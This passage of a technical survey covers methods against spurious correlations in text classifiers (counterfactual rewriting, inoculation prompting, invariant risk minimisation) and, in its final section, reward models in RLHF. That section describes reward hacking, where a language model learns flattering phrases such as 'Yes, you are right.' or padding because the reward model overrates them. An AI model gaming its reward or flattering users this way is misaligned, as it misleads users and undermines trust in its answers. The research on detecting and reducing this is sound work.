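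Swapping single words can produce wrong labels, though. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, give the example of a reviewer who unfortunately had to rent a games console but can't wait to buy the game. A word-swapping program changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", and the review stayed positive. Their method let a language model rewrite the sentence more freely while keeping the main nouns. Training on these rewrites gave better results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp than training on minimal automatic edits, and mostly better results than training on human edits. This fits Joshi and He's explanation, because freer rewriting probably changes more of the genuine cues at once.

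Current language models can write much more fluent edits, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* uses them to target known artifacts. Jaimes first listed the two-word phrases most closely tied to each SNLI label. "Nobody is", for example, occurred 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premise to change the label but left the hypothesis unchanged, so each phrase appeared once with its usual label and once with a different one. A panel of language models checked the results, and a pair was discarded if there was any disagreement.

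Training only on these pairs might make a model forget what it had learned from ordinary data. Jaimes therefore mixed 29,262 original and rewritten pairs with an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn afresh for each pass through the data. The model got both versions right for 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell by about one point, to 88.4%.

Those test pairs came from the same rewriting process as the training pairs, so the gain has the same weakness as high scores on the edited film reviews. Some of the rewrites may also strengthen a different shortcut. To make "A tall human standing" an entailment, GPT-5-mini added "tall" to the premise, which increases its word overlap with the hypothesis. Testing the model on HANS would show whether it had learned to rely on word overlap instead.

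*CoBA* (2025) tries to counter several biases at once. It breaks a text into short statements of who did what to whom, changes some of them, and has a language model write a new text from the result. The study found signs that texts generated to correct one model's biases may not help another model, so an analyst might have to generate new texts after changing models.

### Rewriting clinical notes in another caregiver's style

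Rewriting can instead change the spurious feature and keep the label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) applied this to models that read clinical notes. Hospitals often send patients with a certain condition to certain staff, so a model can learn to recognise a caregiver's writing style instead of the signs of the condition. This no longer works at another hospital, where other people write the notes.

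In their causal graph, the patient's condition Y determines the relevant medical content, and this content and the caregiver C together determine the text. The condition and the caregiver are correlated, and only this correlation may change between hospitals. The task is therefore anticausal. Ideally, the training data would contain every note as each of the K caregivers would have written it, always with the original label. Training would then minimise the average loss over all N × K versions:

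(1 / NK) × sum over notes i and caregivers c of loss( f(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ(c) is caregiver c's version of note i. If the versions are perfect, all caregivers are equally common for every condition, which reweighting also tries to achieve. Feder and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of each method. The bound for reweighting grows as the association between caregiver and condition gets stronger. The bound for rewriting doesn't, but it includes the distance between the rewritten notes and the notes the caregivers would really have written. More data reduces the error from reweighting, but it doesn't remove the error caused by inaccurate rewrites.

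Good rewriting needs information from outside the note. Suppose one caregiver usually sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A language model that imitated this caregiver's notes might add a false high reading to the note of a healthy patient. The researchers therefore used patient data M, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. They assume that among patients with the same M, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written:

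X(c) ⊥ C | M

This fails if staff assign patients based on something missing from the records. It also requires each caregiver to have seen patients of every kind, because otherwise there are no examples to imitate.

One version of the method works by matching. It finds notes that the chosen caregiver wrote about similar patients and asks a language model to rewrite the original in the same style. For the main hospital experiments, the researchers instead used difference-in-differences, a technique from economics that compares changes over time. It relies on the fact that a patient's file contains progress notes from during the stay and a discharge summary from the end:

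1. Take patient i, whose last progress note and discharge summary came from the same caregiver.
2. Find patient j, who had similar medications and laboratory results and the same caregiver at first, but whose discharge summary came from caregiver c.
3. Turn the notes into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their content) and calculate how patient j's vector changed between the progress note and the summary.
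4. Add this change to the vector of patient i's progress note.

x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,before + (xⱼ − xⱼ,before)

If one of the numbers went from 3 to 7 for patient j and was 2 in patient i's progress note, the estimate for patient i is 6. Subtracting the earlier note removes whatever was permanently different about patient j. The method assumes the remaining change would have been the same for both patients. That is doubtful if one of them recovered and the other got worse in a way that the medications and laboratory results don't show. The result is also a vector, so no doctor can read it to check whether it is plausible.

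Feder and colleagues trained their models on MIMIC-III, a collection of more than two million intensive care notes from a Boston hospital, and tested them on records from other institutions. In finding mentions of medical conditions, their method improved precision (the share of the model's findings that were right) by over 7 points compared with ordinary training, and recall (the share of the true conditions that the model found) by over 8. Reweighting, independence penalties and training on the worst group also helped, but less. The method brought no improvement on notes from the original hospital, as expected, since the caregivers' styles were still informative there.

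The method's advantage over reweighting can be small. In a task of spotting personal details about patients, the F1 score at the new hospitals was 66.9 with ordinary training, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with the method. Hospitals also differ in their patients and forms, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from removing the caregivers' styles. The gain probably didn't come from extra data alone, because adding notes that a language model generated without any matching helped much less.

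### The restaurant reviews

Feder and colleagues tested the matching version on restaurant reviews. They removed reviews until mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall rating, then evaluated the models on data where that correlation had changed. A simple word-based model predicted whether the rating was at least 3 out of 5. For the full method, they paired reviews that had the same ratings but differed in whether they mentioned food, and asked GPT-4 to rewrite one to resemble the other.

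| Training method | Texts added | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy after the correlation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Rewriting in the style of a random review | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Rewriting in the style of a review with the same ratings | 926 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Full method | 2,537 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Rewriting without a plan was worse than doing nothing, both before and after the change. A random partner may have a different rating, so imitating it could change the text's sentiment while the label stays the same. The full method's lead is harder to interpret because it also added more than twice as many texts as the other kinds of rewriting.

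A simulation by Feder and colleagues suggests that the rewriting doesn't have to be perfect. They represented texts as lists of numbers and moved the spurious part only some of the way towards its new value. When the correlation was strong, the augmented data gave better results than reweighting even if the edits went only a fifth of the way on average. However, the simulated edits never damaged the genuine cues, whereas a language model's edits might.

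### Stating the correlation in the prompt

Inoculation prompting leaves the texts and labels unchanged and adds an instruction to each training prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it with Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews from the same dataset. On a sentiment scale from 0 to 4, they kept reviews that mentioned ambiance only if they scored 3 or 4, and other reviews only if they scored 0 to 2. The correlation was therefore perfect, so there were no exceptions that reweighting could have given more weight.

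During training, the researchers included a statement in the prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". They then removed the statement and tested the model on reviews with the opposite correlation. The model did much better than one trained without the statement, and the best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. Statements about the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit depends on naming the right feature.

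The likely reason is that training changes a model only as far as its answers differ from the training labels. If the instruction already makes the model give higher scores for ambiance, there is little left for training to teach. Wichers and colleagues describe this with a rough formula:

Change without the instruction = k × (reliance that the data reward − reliance that the instruction already produces)

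The factor k measures how far learning under the instruction carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's reliance on a feature starts at 10, that ordinary training raises it to 90, and that k is 1. If an instruction first raises the reliance to 80, training adds only the remaining 10, and the model ends up at 20 without the instruction. Consistent with this, the statements that most increased the untrained model's use of ambiance also tended to protect best against learning that reliance, with a correlation of 0.90. An analyst can therefore compare candidate wordings on the untrained model before any training.

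Inoculation prompting takes much less work than rewriting thousands of texts, and the researchers found no significant loss when they used it on data without the spurious correlation. But it needs a model that follows instructions, which rules out classifiers like BERT, and an analyst who can describe the feature in words. The trained model also relied more on ambiance if later prompted to. In other tasks, small changes in wording made a large difference, and early experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. It isn't clear whether inoculation prompting works better than rewriting, because the two studies used the same collection of reviews but different features, models and measures of accuracy.

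### Rewriting at the time of use

People who use a language model often have no access to its training data. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrite the text that the model is about to classify instead. A second language model produces one version of the text for each value of the spurious feature, such as a biography with male pronouns and the same biography with female pronouns. The prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's predictions across the versions. It doesn't depend on which version was the original, provided that the weights don't.

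The two-cue task shows how to choose the weights. For a text whose genuine cue is +1, a model trained in the ordinary way gives label +1 a probability of 96% if the feature is also +1 and 25% if it is −1. The plain average is 61%. This gives the right decision but too little confidence, because the cue is in fact right 75% of the time. In the training data, however, 70% of texts with this cue had the feature +1, and weights of 70% and 30% give

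0.7 × 96.4% + 0.3 × 25% = 75%

Matton and colleagues prove that weights of this kind produce the best predictor whose error doesn't depend on the association between feature and label. They assume an anticausal task, a perfect editor and a model that has learned the training distribution exactly. Equal weights rank texts in the same order as the best predictor, so they are enough to decide which texts to examine first, but not to state probabilities.

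The correct weights depend on training data that the user can't see. The researchers estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to each version of the text, and use equal weights if any of three checks fails. One check tests whether nearly all the weight goes to the same feature value across texts, which may only mean that the editor writes more fluently for that value. In tests with six language models on two classification tasks, this procedure did better than other corrections that need no retraining. It often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data, but it requires extra rewriting and extra predictions for every text.

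## Training on several data sources and comparing with ordinary training

Most of the remedies so far require someone to identify the spurious feature. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead requires training data from several environments, meaning data sources that differ in how strongly the feature predicts the label. It trains a model to rely on patterns that predict the label in the same way in every source. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which proposed the method in 2019, notes that researchers usually shuffle their sources together, which loses information about how the sources differ.

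### Two sources and two best weights

Suppose the data for the two-cue task come from two sources. The genuine cue agrees with the label in 75% of texts in both, but the spurious feature agrees with it in 80% of texts in one source and 90% in the other. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label +1 are:

80% source: G × ln 3 + S × ln 4

90% source: G × ln 3 + S × ln 9

The best weight for the cue is ln 3, or about 1.10, in both sources, so a model given only the cue can have the best weight for both. The best weight for the feature is 1.39 in one source and 2.20 in the other, so no model that uses the feature can have the best weights for both.

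IRM turns this into a rule for training. Let Φ be the part of the model that extracts information from the text, w the classifier on top of it, and R_e the average loss in environment e. The aim is to

minimise the sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over all environments, where w must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment

This is hard to compute, because checking the condition means solving a separate training problem for each environment. The practical version lets Φ produce the final score and multiplies that score by a number w, which stays fixed at 1:

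minimise the sum over all environments of R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²

The slope shows whether scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the model is underconfident or overconfident there.

In the pooled data, the feature agrees with the label 85% of the time, so ordinary training gives the feature a weight of 1.73. At this weight, the slope is +0.058 in the 80% source, where the model is overconfident, and −0.058 in the 90% source, where it is underconfident. These slopes cancel out in ordinary training, but their squares add up to a positive number. A model that uses only the cue has a slope of zero in both sources.

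But those squares are tiny, so a weak penalty would change little. Ignoring the feature raises the total loss by 0.42, so λ has to exceed about 62 before the cue-only model has a lower objective value than the pooled one.

The coloured digits have the same percentages as this example. When colour agreed with the label in only 10% of test images, ordinary training scored 17.1% and IRM 66.9%. A model trained on greyscale images scored 73.0%, and the theoretical limit was 75%. On the training sources, ordinary training scored 87.4% and IRM 70.8%.

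### What the practical penalty can miss

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical penalty can miss the invariant solution and produce a model that generalises worse than ordinary training. The two-cue task can illustrate one way this happens. Suppose the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time and a model always follows the cue. Its confidence is 99% when the feature points to the same label as the cue and 71% when it doesn't.

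This model has a penalty of zero in both sources, because its overconfidence on some texts cancels its underconfidence on others. Its average training loss is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for a model that ignores the feature, so IRM selects it. If the feature later agrees with the label in only 10% of texts, the selected model's loss rises to 0.52, while the other model's stays at 0.20. The selected model would still classify 95% of texts correctly, but its probabilities would be badly wrong.

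The choice of environments matters as well. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which correlations are spurious. Splitting the data by an arbitrary property can create new spurious correlations. The original theory covers linear models and requires the number of environments to grow with the number of features, although two were enough for the coloured digits.

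### Why the annotation direction still matters

IRM assumes that P(Y | the features the model extracts) can be the same in every source. In a causal task, this is plausible if readers apply the same standard everywhere, even when the mix of texts differs. In an anticausal task, the assumption also requires label frequencies to be the same across sources. If +1 makes up 50% of one source and 80% of another, then by Bayes' rule the log-odds of +1 are higher by ln 4 in the second, so even the cue-only model is no longer the best for both.

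Grunenwald and colleagues point out this problem and avoid it by keeping the labels balanced. An analyst with anticausal data can do the same by resampling each source, which doesn't change how people write for each label.

With causal data, balancing the labels in each source can do harm. Suppose readers label reviews from two sources by the same standard, but one source covers better products, so 80% of its reviews are positive. Resampling that source to 50% positive divides the odds of a positive label by four in that source alone. Reviews with the same meaning then have different label probabilities in the two sources, which removes the stable relationship that IRM looks for.

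*Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue between two fictional students about which direction is more common. One rejects Schölkopf's view that recognising digits is anticausal, arguing that people labelled the images in most datasets afterwards. If annotators largely agree and use the same standard everywhere, P(Y | X) should be stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of working. The students make an exception for labels that don't come from the input, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray. By this argument, IRM should usually help less with text that readers labelled than with text that people wrote to fit a label.

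### The 2026 experiments on text

Grunenwald and colleagues, whose results for ordinary training appeared earlier, mainly tested IRM. They trained each model on two environments. When the spurious correlation came from writing texts to fit the label or from selection, the spurious feature matched the label in 70% of texts in one environment, 90% in the other and none in the test set. When it came from confounding, they varied how accurately an inserted word reflected the hidden variable.

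Both methods trained the same single layer on top of DistilBERT, a language model whose 66 million parameters stayed fixed. Any difference in the results should therefore come from the training objective.

| Task | Source of the correlation | IRM accuracy after reversal | Gain over ordinary training, in points | Loss if the correlation stays, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (causal) | Writing to fit the label | 67.2% | 55.5 | 5.6 |
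| Helpfulness (causal) | Confounding | 63.8% | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Helpfulness (causal) | Selection | 72.1% | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| News topic (causal) | Writing to fit the label | 79.8% | 38.1 | 4.1 |
| News topic (causal) | Confounding | 69.9% | 45.5 | 11.7 |
| News topic (causal) | Selection | 83.6% | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Film genre (anticausal) | Writing to fit the label | 72.8% | 58.1 | 2.2 |
| Film genre (anticausal) | Confounding | 69.1% | 6.9 | 2.2 |
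| Film genre (anticausal) | Selection | 70.1% | 49.2 | 7.8 |

IRM did better than ordinary training in all nine cases when the correlation reversed and worse in all nine when it didn't. It worked in both annotation directions, but the anticausal result depends on the balanced labels. The gain generally grew as the two environments became more different, although a small difference was often enough to help.

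IRM's advantage also depended on how clearly the text indicated the label. In one set of runs on news topics with inserted words, when all the training labels were correct, ordinary training scored 81% after the reversal and IRM scored 73%. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, ordinary training fell to 31% and IRM rose to 81%.

The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by comparing accuracy after the reversal, which someone preparing for an unknown shift couldn't do. In their search over penalty strengths, ordinary training beat every version of IRM in all 12 confounding settings, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that IRM consistently did better.

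The confounding tests also cover only one kind of change, in which the hidden variable stays equally common and keeps the same effect on the label. Grunenwald and colleagues expect IRM to fail if that effect varies between environments. If only the hidden variable's frequency changes, as when a site starts to sell fewer books, the result depends on whether the text contains enough stable information about the label.

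### Biographies and actor names

Two further experiments used more realistic features. In the biographies described earlier, gender matched the usual gender for the profession in 99% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test set. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%. Accuracy improved for every pair, by an average of 44 points for professions of similar meaning and 27 points for dissimilar ones. For attorney and paralegal, accuracy with IRM was still only 47.1%.

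Flipping a quarter of the training labels made the model unusually likely to rely on gender. In a single run with six professions, a model trained the ordinary way still scored 70.6% after the reversal, far above the 17% expected from guessing.

The other experiment used film reviews in which some actors' names had been replaced, so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The names matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. λ is again the strength of the penalty.

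| Training method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with a misleading actor | Average drop caused by a misleading actor, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.9% | 57.4% | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | not reported | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 67.1% | 4.9 |

The stronger penalty reduced reliance on the names but lowered overall accuracy. The average drop of 4.9 points understates the model's remaining reliance on the names because it combines two opposite effects. Morgan Freeman's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points, while Adam Sandler's raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1. The penalty had overcorrected for Sandler's name, which the model had started to treat as a mild sign of praise.

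These experiments are good evidence that IRM can remove a shortcut under favourable conditions. IRM's main practical attraction is that it doesn't require knowing the spurious feature, but the experiments don't test this because the researchers used that feature to build the environments. An analyst who knows the feature could use reweighting or an independence penalty instead, and the study didn't compare IRM with either.

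### Weaker results with natural sources

Results are much less encouraging when the environments are simply existing data sources. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't*, tested the method on natural language inference, first with artificial data and an artificial bias, then with real data and an artificial bias, and finally with real data and its natural biases. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM brought little benefit when MNLI's genres served as environments, but did better when the environments were built to differ in a known bias.

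A likely reason is that MNLI's genres differ mainly in their premises, while the hypotheses predict the label about equally well in all of them. IRM can't remove a shortcut that is equally useful in every environment, because such a shortcut counts as a stable pattern under its criterion.

Broader benchmarks give similar results. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a 2021 collection of naturally occurring shifts that includes text tasks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods on image datasets under realistic conditions and, according to Nastl and Hardt, found none that did systematically better than ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) gives results for recognising objects across art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Ordinary training averaged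 60.6%, IRM 58.0%, and a few other methods about 62%.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, argue that the theory behind such methods usually assumes many or very diverse training sources. With only a few sources, nobody can check whether a pattern that is stable in training will stay stable elsewhere, and a method that enforces stability may discard information needed in the new setting. They also note that ensembles, which combine several trained models or average their weights, have beaten ordinary training by a large margin. Combining models probably reduces the chance of losing a useful feature.

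A large network can also make the penalty ineffective by memorising its training data. If it classifies every training example correctly and with near certainty, its loss and the slope are close to zero in every environment, whichever features it uses.

Choosing the penalty's strength is difficult for a related reason. A common approach is to leave out one source, train on the rest and test on the one left out. Suppose the feature and the label agree in 80%, 85% and 90% of texts in three sources. Whichever source the analyst leaves out, following the feature scores at least 80% and following the cue scores 75%. The analyst would therefore choose ordinary training every time, even if the correlation later reversed. Validation data has to include enough texts in which the feature and the label disagree.

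### Do causal predictors generalise better at all?

Nastl and Hardt raise a more general objection in their study of tabular data. They found that models using all features beat models using only causal ones. They also tested IRM and four related causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training sources. None of these methods improved on ordinary models that used a broad selection of possibly causal features, and those models did no better than ordinary models that used all features.

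Even features caused by the outcome were useful. In predicting diabetes, for example, education is a plausible cause and high blood pressure a plausible effect. In all five tasks with such effects, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new setting. The causal features alone were often too weak to predict the outcome well, and in seven of the 16 tasks, models that used only those features mostly predicted the most common label.

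The results held up when the researchers reclassified individual features and when they tried 500 random subsets per task. The one notable exception was in predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where accuracy in the new setting improved after the researchers removed the skill being tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

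*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, the reply mentioned earlier, uses a simulation to show when causal features should win. The outcome depends on a causal feature x and several non-causal features r:

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

In training, s is 1. The model with all features is more accurate than the causal model if s stays 1 in the test, but less accurate if s becomes −1. The tabular datasets were closer to the case where s stays 1. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions often hold in such data.

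Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly concludes that benchmarks can test causal methods properly only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much weaker. Models that are more accurate on the original data are usually more accurate on the new data too, but such benchmarks lack this pattern. An analyst with some labelled texts from the new setting can check for it. If the pattern is strong, the most accurate ordinary model is probably the best choice.

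### When a few labelled examples are available

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied when causal knowledge helps an analyst fit a linear regression with plenty of data from the old setting and a few labelled examples from the new one. The analyst starts with candidate models, each trained on the old data with a different set of features that might be stable. In a medical example, one set contains only the causes of a disease, and another adds a symptom that may have changed between two groups of patients.

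The new examples are enough to find the best candidate if its advantage in average squared error over the others is at least of the order of

log(number of candidates) / (number of new labelled examples)

With 16 candidates and 100 new examples, this threshold is about 0.03, ignoring constants. Below it, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the list. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may need an advantage of about 0.17, because the formula for that method includes a square root.

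Kostin and colleagues reach the smaller threshold with a more careful procedure. It discards candidates that are clearly worse than a model trained only on the new examples, and returns that model if no candidates are left. Otherwise it combines the remaining candidates, drops those whose predictions are far from the combination's, and repeats.

They also show that larger shifts create larger differences between the candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful when the setting has changed a lot. They give two reasons why invariant methods often perform worse than ordinary training in practice. The available sources usually aren't enough to identify the stable features, and those features may predict poorly in the setting of interest.

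### How far this applies to text

In an anticausal text task, every word is an effect of the label, so restricting a model to causal features would leave it with no input. The useful distinction is between stable patterns, such as "delicious" in Eisenstein's example, and unstable ones, such as "pizza".

The tabular results for IRM are more relevant, because IRM learns what to extract and doesn't need a list of causes. They agree with the weak results on natural text sources. But some text datasets contain shortcuts that are stronger and easier to remove than any in the tabular data, because the shortcuts come from one group of writers following one set of instructions. The correlation is most likely to change a lot in these datasets, and a causal remedy has the best chance of working on them. Nastl and Hardt leave open the question of other kinds of data and mention promising results on images.

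The theory of Kostin and colleagues doesn't cover text classifiers, but its main lesson probably applies to them. A small labelled sample can reveal a large difference between models, but detecting a small one takes many more examples. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 40% of new texts and their accuracies differ by 20 points. About 35 labelled texts are enough to bring the 95% margin of error down to the size of that difference. If they disagree on 20% of texts and differ by five points, it takes about 300.

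### Choosing between the options

The results of Grunenwald and colleagues allow a rough calculation of when IRM is worth its cost. If the correlation will either stay the same or reverse completely, IRM gives higher expected accuracy when the probability of reversal exceeds

loss if the correlation stays / (loss if it stays + gain if it reverses)

For film genres with inserted words, the threshold is 2.2 / (2.2 + 58.1), or about 4%. For news topics with selection by article length, it is 4.5 / (4.5 + 8.0), or 36%. The other seven cases fall in between. These thresholds are probably too favourable to IRM, because the researchers tuned the penalty on reversed data and most real correlations weaken without reversing. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, whereas an analyst might accept more errors on average to protect a small group of users.

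The best starting point depends on what the analyst expects to change:

| Expected situation | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| The feature will keep its relationship to the label | Ordinary training |
| Readers labelled by meaning, and only the mix of texts will change | Ordinary training with a stronger model and more varied texts |
| A known feature's link to the label will weaken or reverse | A penalty, reweighting or rewriting that fits the source of the correlation |
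| Unknown shortcuts vary between sources, but the genuine signal is stable | IRM, with balanced labels if the task is anticausal |
| Nobody knows what will change | Ordinary training, tested on a labelled sample from the new setting |

A larger pretrained model is worth trying in most of these situations because it may process meaning well enough to rely less on the shortcut. Prompting it without further training also avoids teaching it one group of annotators' habits. Fine-tuning it on the biased data can bring the shortcut back, so a fine-tuned large model needs the same tests as a small one.

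The experiments with DistilBERT can't show whether IRM would still help a much stronger model. Testing this would require training the stronger model with and without IRM, with equal tuning and several random seeds for each. Comparing one model trained with carefully tuned IRM to a different, untuned model would mix up the effects of the method, the model and the tuning.

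## Applying the method to reward models trained on human preferences

A reward model scores a language model's responses during training, because people could not read them all. It learns from pairs of responses that people compared. If the preferred responses share a spurious feature, such as length or flattery, the reward model may learn to score it highly, and the language model may then learn to produce it.

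### From preferences to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training minimises the average of

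−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

over all pairs. This is ordinary training, with the two responses as the input and the judge's choice as the label.

Developers then train the language model to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different responses have changed, and β sets its weight. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

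### The direction of preference data

Judges form their preferences by reading responses that already exist, so reward modelling is normally a causal task. A feature like length could still have become correlated with the preference in several ways. Careful writers may produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, while the judges respond only to the accuracy. Judges may like length itself, or longer answers may contain more useful information.

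If judges like length itself, a reward model that scores long answers higher predicts their choices correctly. Length is then spurious only in the sense that the developer doesn't want the chatbot to learn this preference.

### Why training creates its own shift

A classifier usually meets distribution shift because the world around it changes. A reward model helps to cause its own, because the language model learns to write whatever scores well. In theory, the best language model for the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to

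(its probability under the starting model) × exp(score / β)

Suppose the starting model uses a flattering phrase in 20% of its responses, the phrase adds 0.3 to the score, and β is 0.1. Among otherwise equal responses, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e³, or about 20, so the share of responses that use it rises from 20% to 83%. The phrase may have been a reasonable sign of quality in the human data, but it now appears in good and bad responses alike.

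This is a covariate shift, since the same people would still judge any given response the same way. It would be harmless if the reward model had learned P(Y | X) exactly, but no reward model has, and training moves the language model towards the responses the reward model overrates.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how such an error can arise. Content and length had a common cause, and length had no effect on the preference. A regression using exact measurements of length but noisy measurements of content gave length a weight of about 0.53, so padding a response raised its reward without improving it. A causal correction reduced the weight to about zero. Kaushik and colleagues found the same effect of measurement noise in their analysis of classifiers.

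### The flattery test

*Beyond Reward Hacking* adds the marginal and conditional penalties to reward model training. In its causal graph, the spurious feature directly influences the judges' preference but is unrelated to the part of the response that a good reward model would use. This graph supports using the marginal penalty, which compares scores across all responses. The researchers also tried the conditional penalty, which makes the comparison separately within the chosen and the rejected responses.

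The flattery test used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but sounds unsure. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, used each one to train a language model, and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt.

| Reward model | Prompts for which all 50 responses contained the phrase |
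|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The differences are large, but this measure probably exaggerates them, because it doesn't count a prompt if only 49 of its 50 responses contain the phrase. If every response had the same chance of containing the phrase, the three figures would correspond to 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8% of responses. Prompts surely differ, so the conditional penalty may have removed far more flattery than these percentages suggest, but we can't tell how much from the table. The user's suggestion was always correct, so the test measures reliance on a stock phrase and provides little evidence about whether a model would agree with something false.

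### Why the conditional penalty did better

Surprisingly, the conditional penalty worked better, although the graph implies the marginal one. The likely reason, which is an inference and not the paper's explanation, is that this data was label-first. The researchers knew which response was preferred and used that to decide where to insert the phrase. The arrow therefore ran from the preference to the phrase, not from the phrase to the preference as in their graph, and the conditional penalty is the appropriate one when the label produces the feature.

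As in the two-cue task, even an ideal model would incur the marginal penalty. Chosen responses should score higher, and they make up 80% of the responses with the phrase but only 20% of those without it, so the two groups' average scores would differ.

This explains why the marginal penalty was a poor fit, but not the whole result. To close the gap, a reward model would have to give responses lower scores for containing the phrase, which should lead to less flattery than under the conditional penalty, not more. Perhaps the marginal penalty was too weak to close the gap. Because the penalty conflicts with predicting the preferences, training may have only partly reduced the model's reliance on the phrase. Comparing the scores of the same responses with and without the phrase would test this.

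The paper's discrimination experiment gives the explanation some support. It used 35,567 examples from Anthropic's human preference data that mention characteristics such as age, gender or race. People had judged existing responses in this data, and the marginal penalty gave the best overall result. The average effect of a person's characteristics on the model's decisions was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal penalty. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so they are only suggestive.

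In the length experiment, the researchers sorted responses into 10 to 30 groups by length and tested two penalties for differences in score between the groups. Both led to higher win rates against the starting model than an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty. Stronger between-group penalties also moved shorter responses up the ranking.

### The accuracy lost on IMDB

In a further experiment, the researchers turned sentiment classification into preference data, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. They filtered the reviews so that every positive one involved a particular concept, such as music in film reviews from IMDB. The table averages the results for three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is for reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average size of the shift, in either direction, that the concept caused in predictions.

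| Reviews | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, marginal | Accuracy, conditional | Bias, ordinary | Bias, marginal | Bias, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Selection produced these correlations, so the conditional penalty should be the right one, and it gave the lowest bias on all three datasets. On IMDB, however, the marginal penalty raised accuracy by 14 points, while the conditional penalty lowered it by 16, to 57.6%. Low bias means little at that accuracy, because a model that guesses at random between two labels also has no bias.

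The penalty may have been too strong. The conditional penalty was three times as high on IMDB as on the other two datasets, and on MNLI an excessive conditional penalty made a classifier give the same answer to every pair. Even when the penalty matches how the data was produced, the analyst therefore still has to check accuracy at several penalty strengths.

### Training on rewritten responses

Both penalties require the analyst to name the spurious feature. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe a method called Crome that instead requires a list of the qualities that should matter. It works in four steps:

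1. A language model lists qualities that make a response good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites responses to make one of these qualities better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version counts as the preferred one.
3. Pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, appear again under an unrelated question, this time labelled as a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and only those that it gets wrong or is unsure about stay in the training data.

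For a tie with a score difference of d, the loss is

−½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

which is smallest when d is zero.

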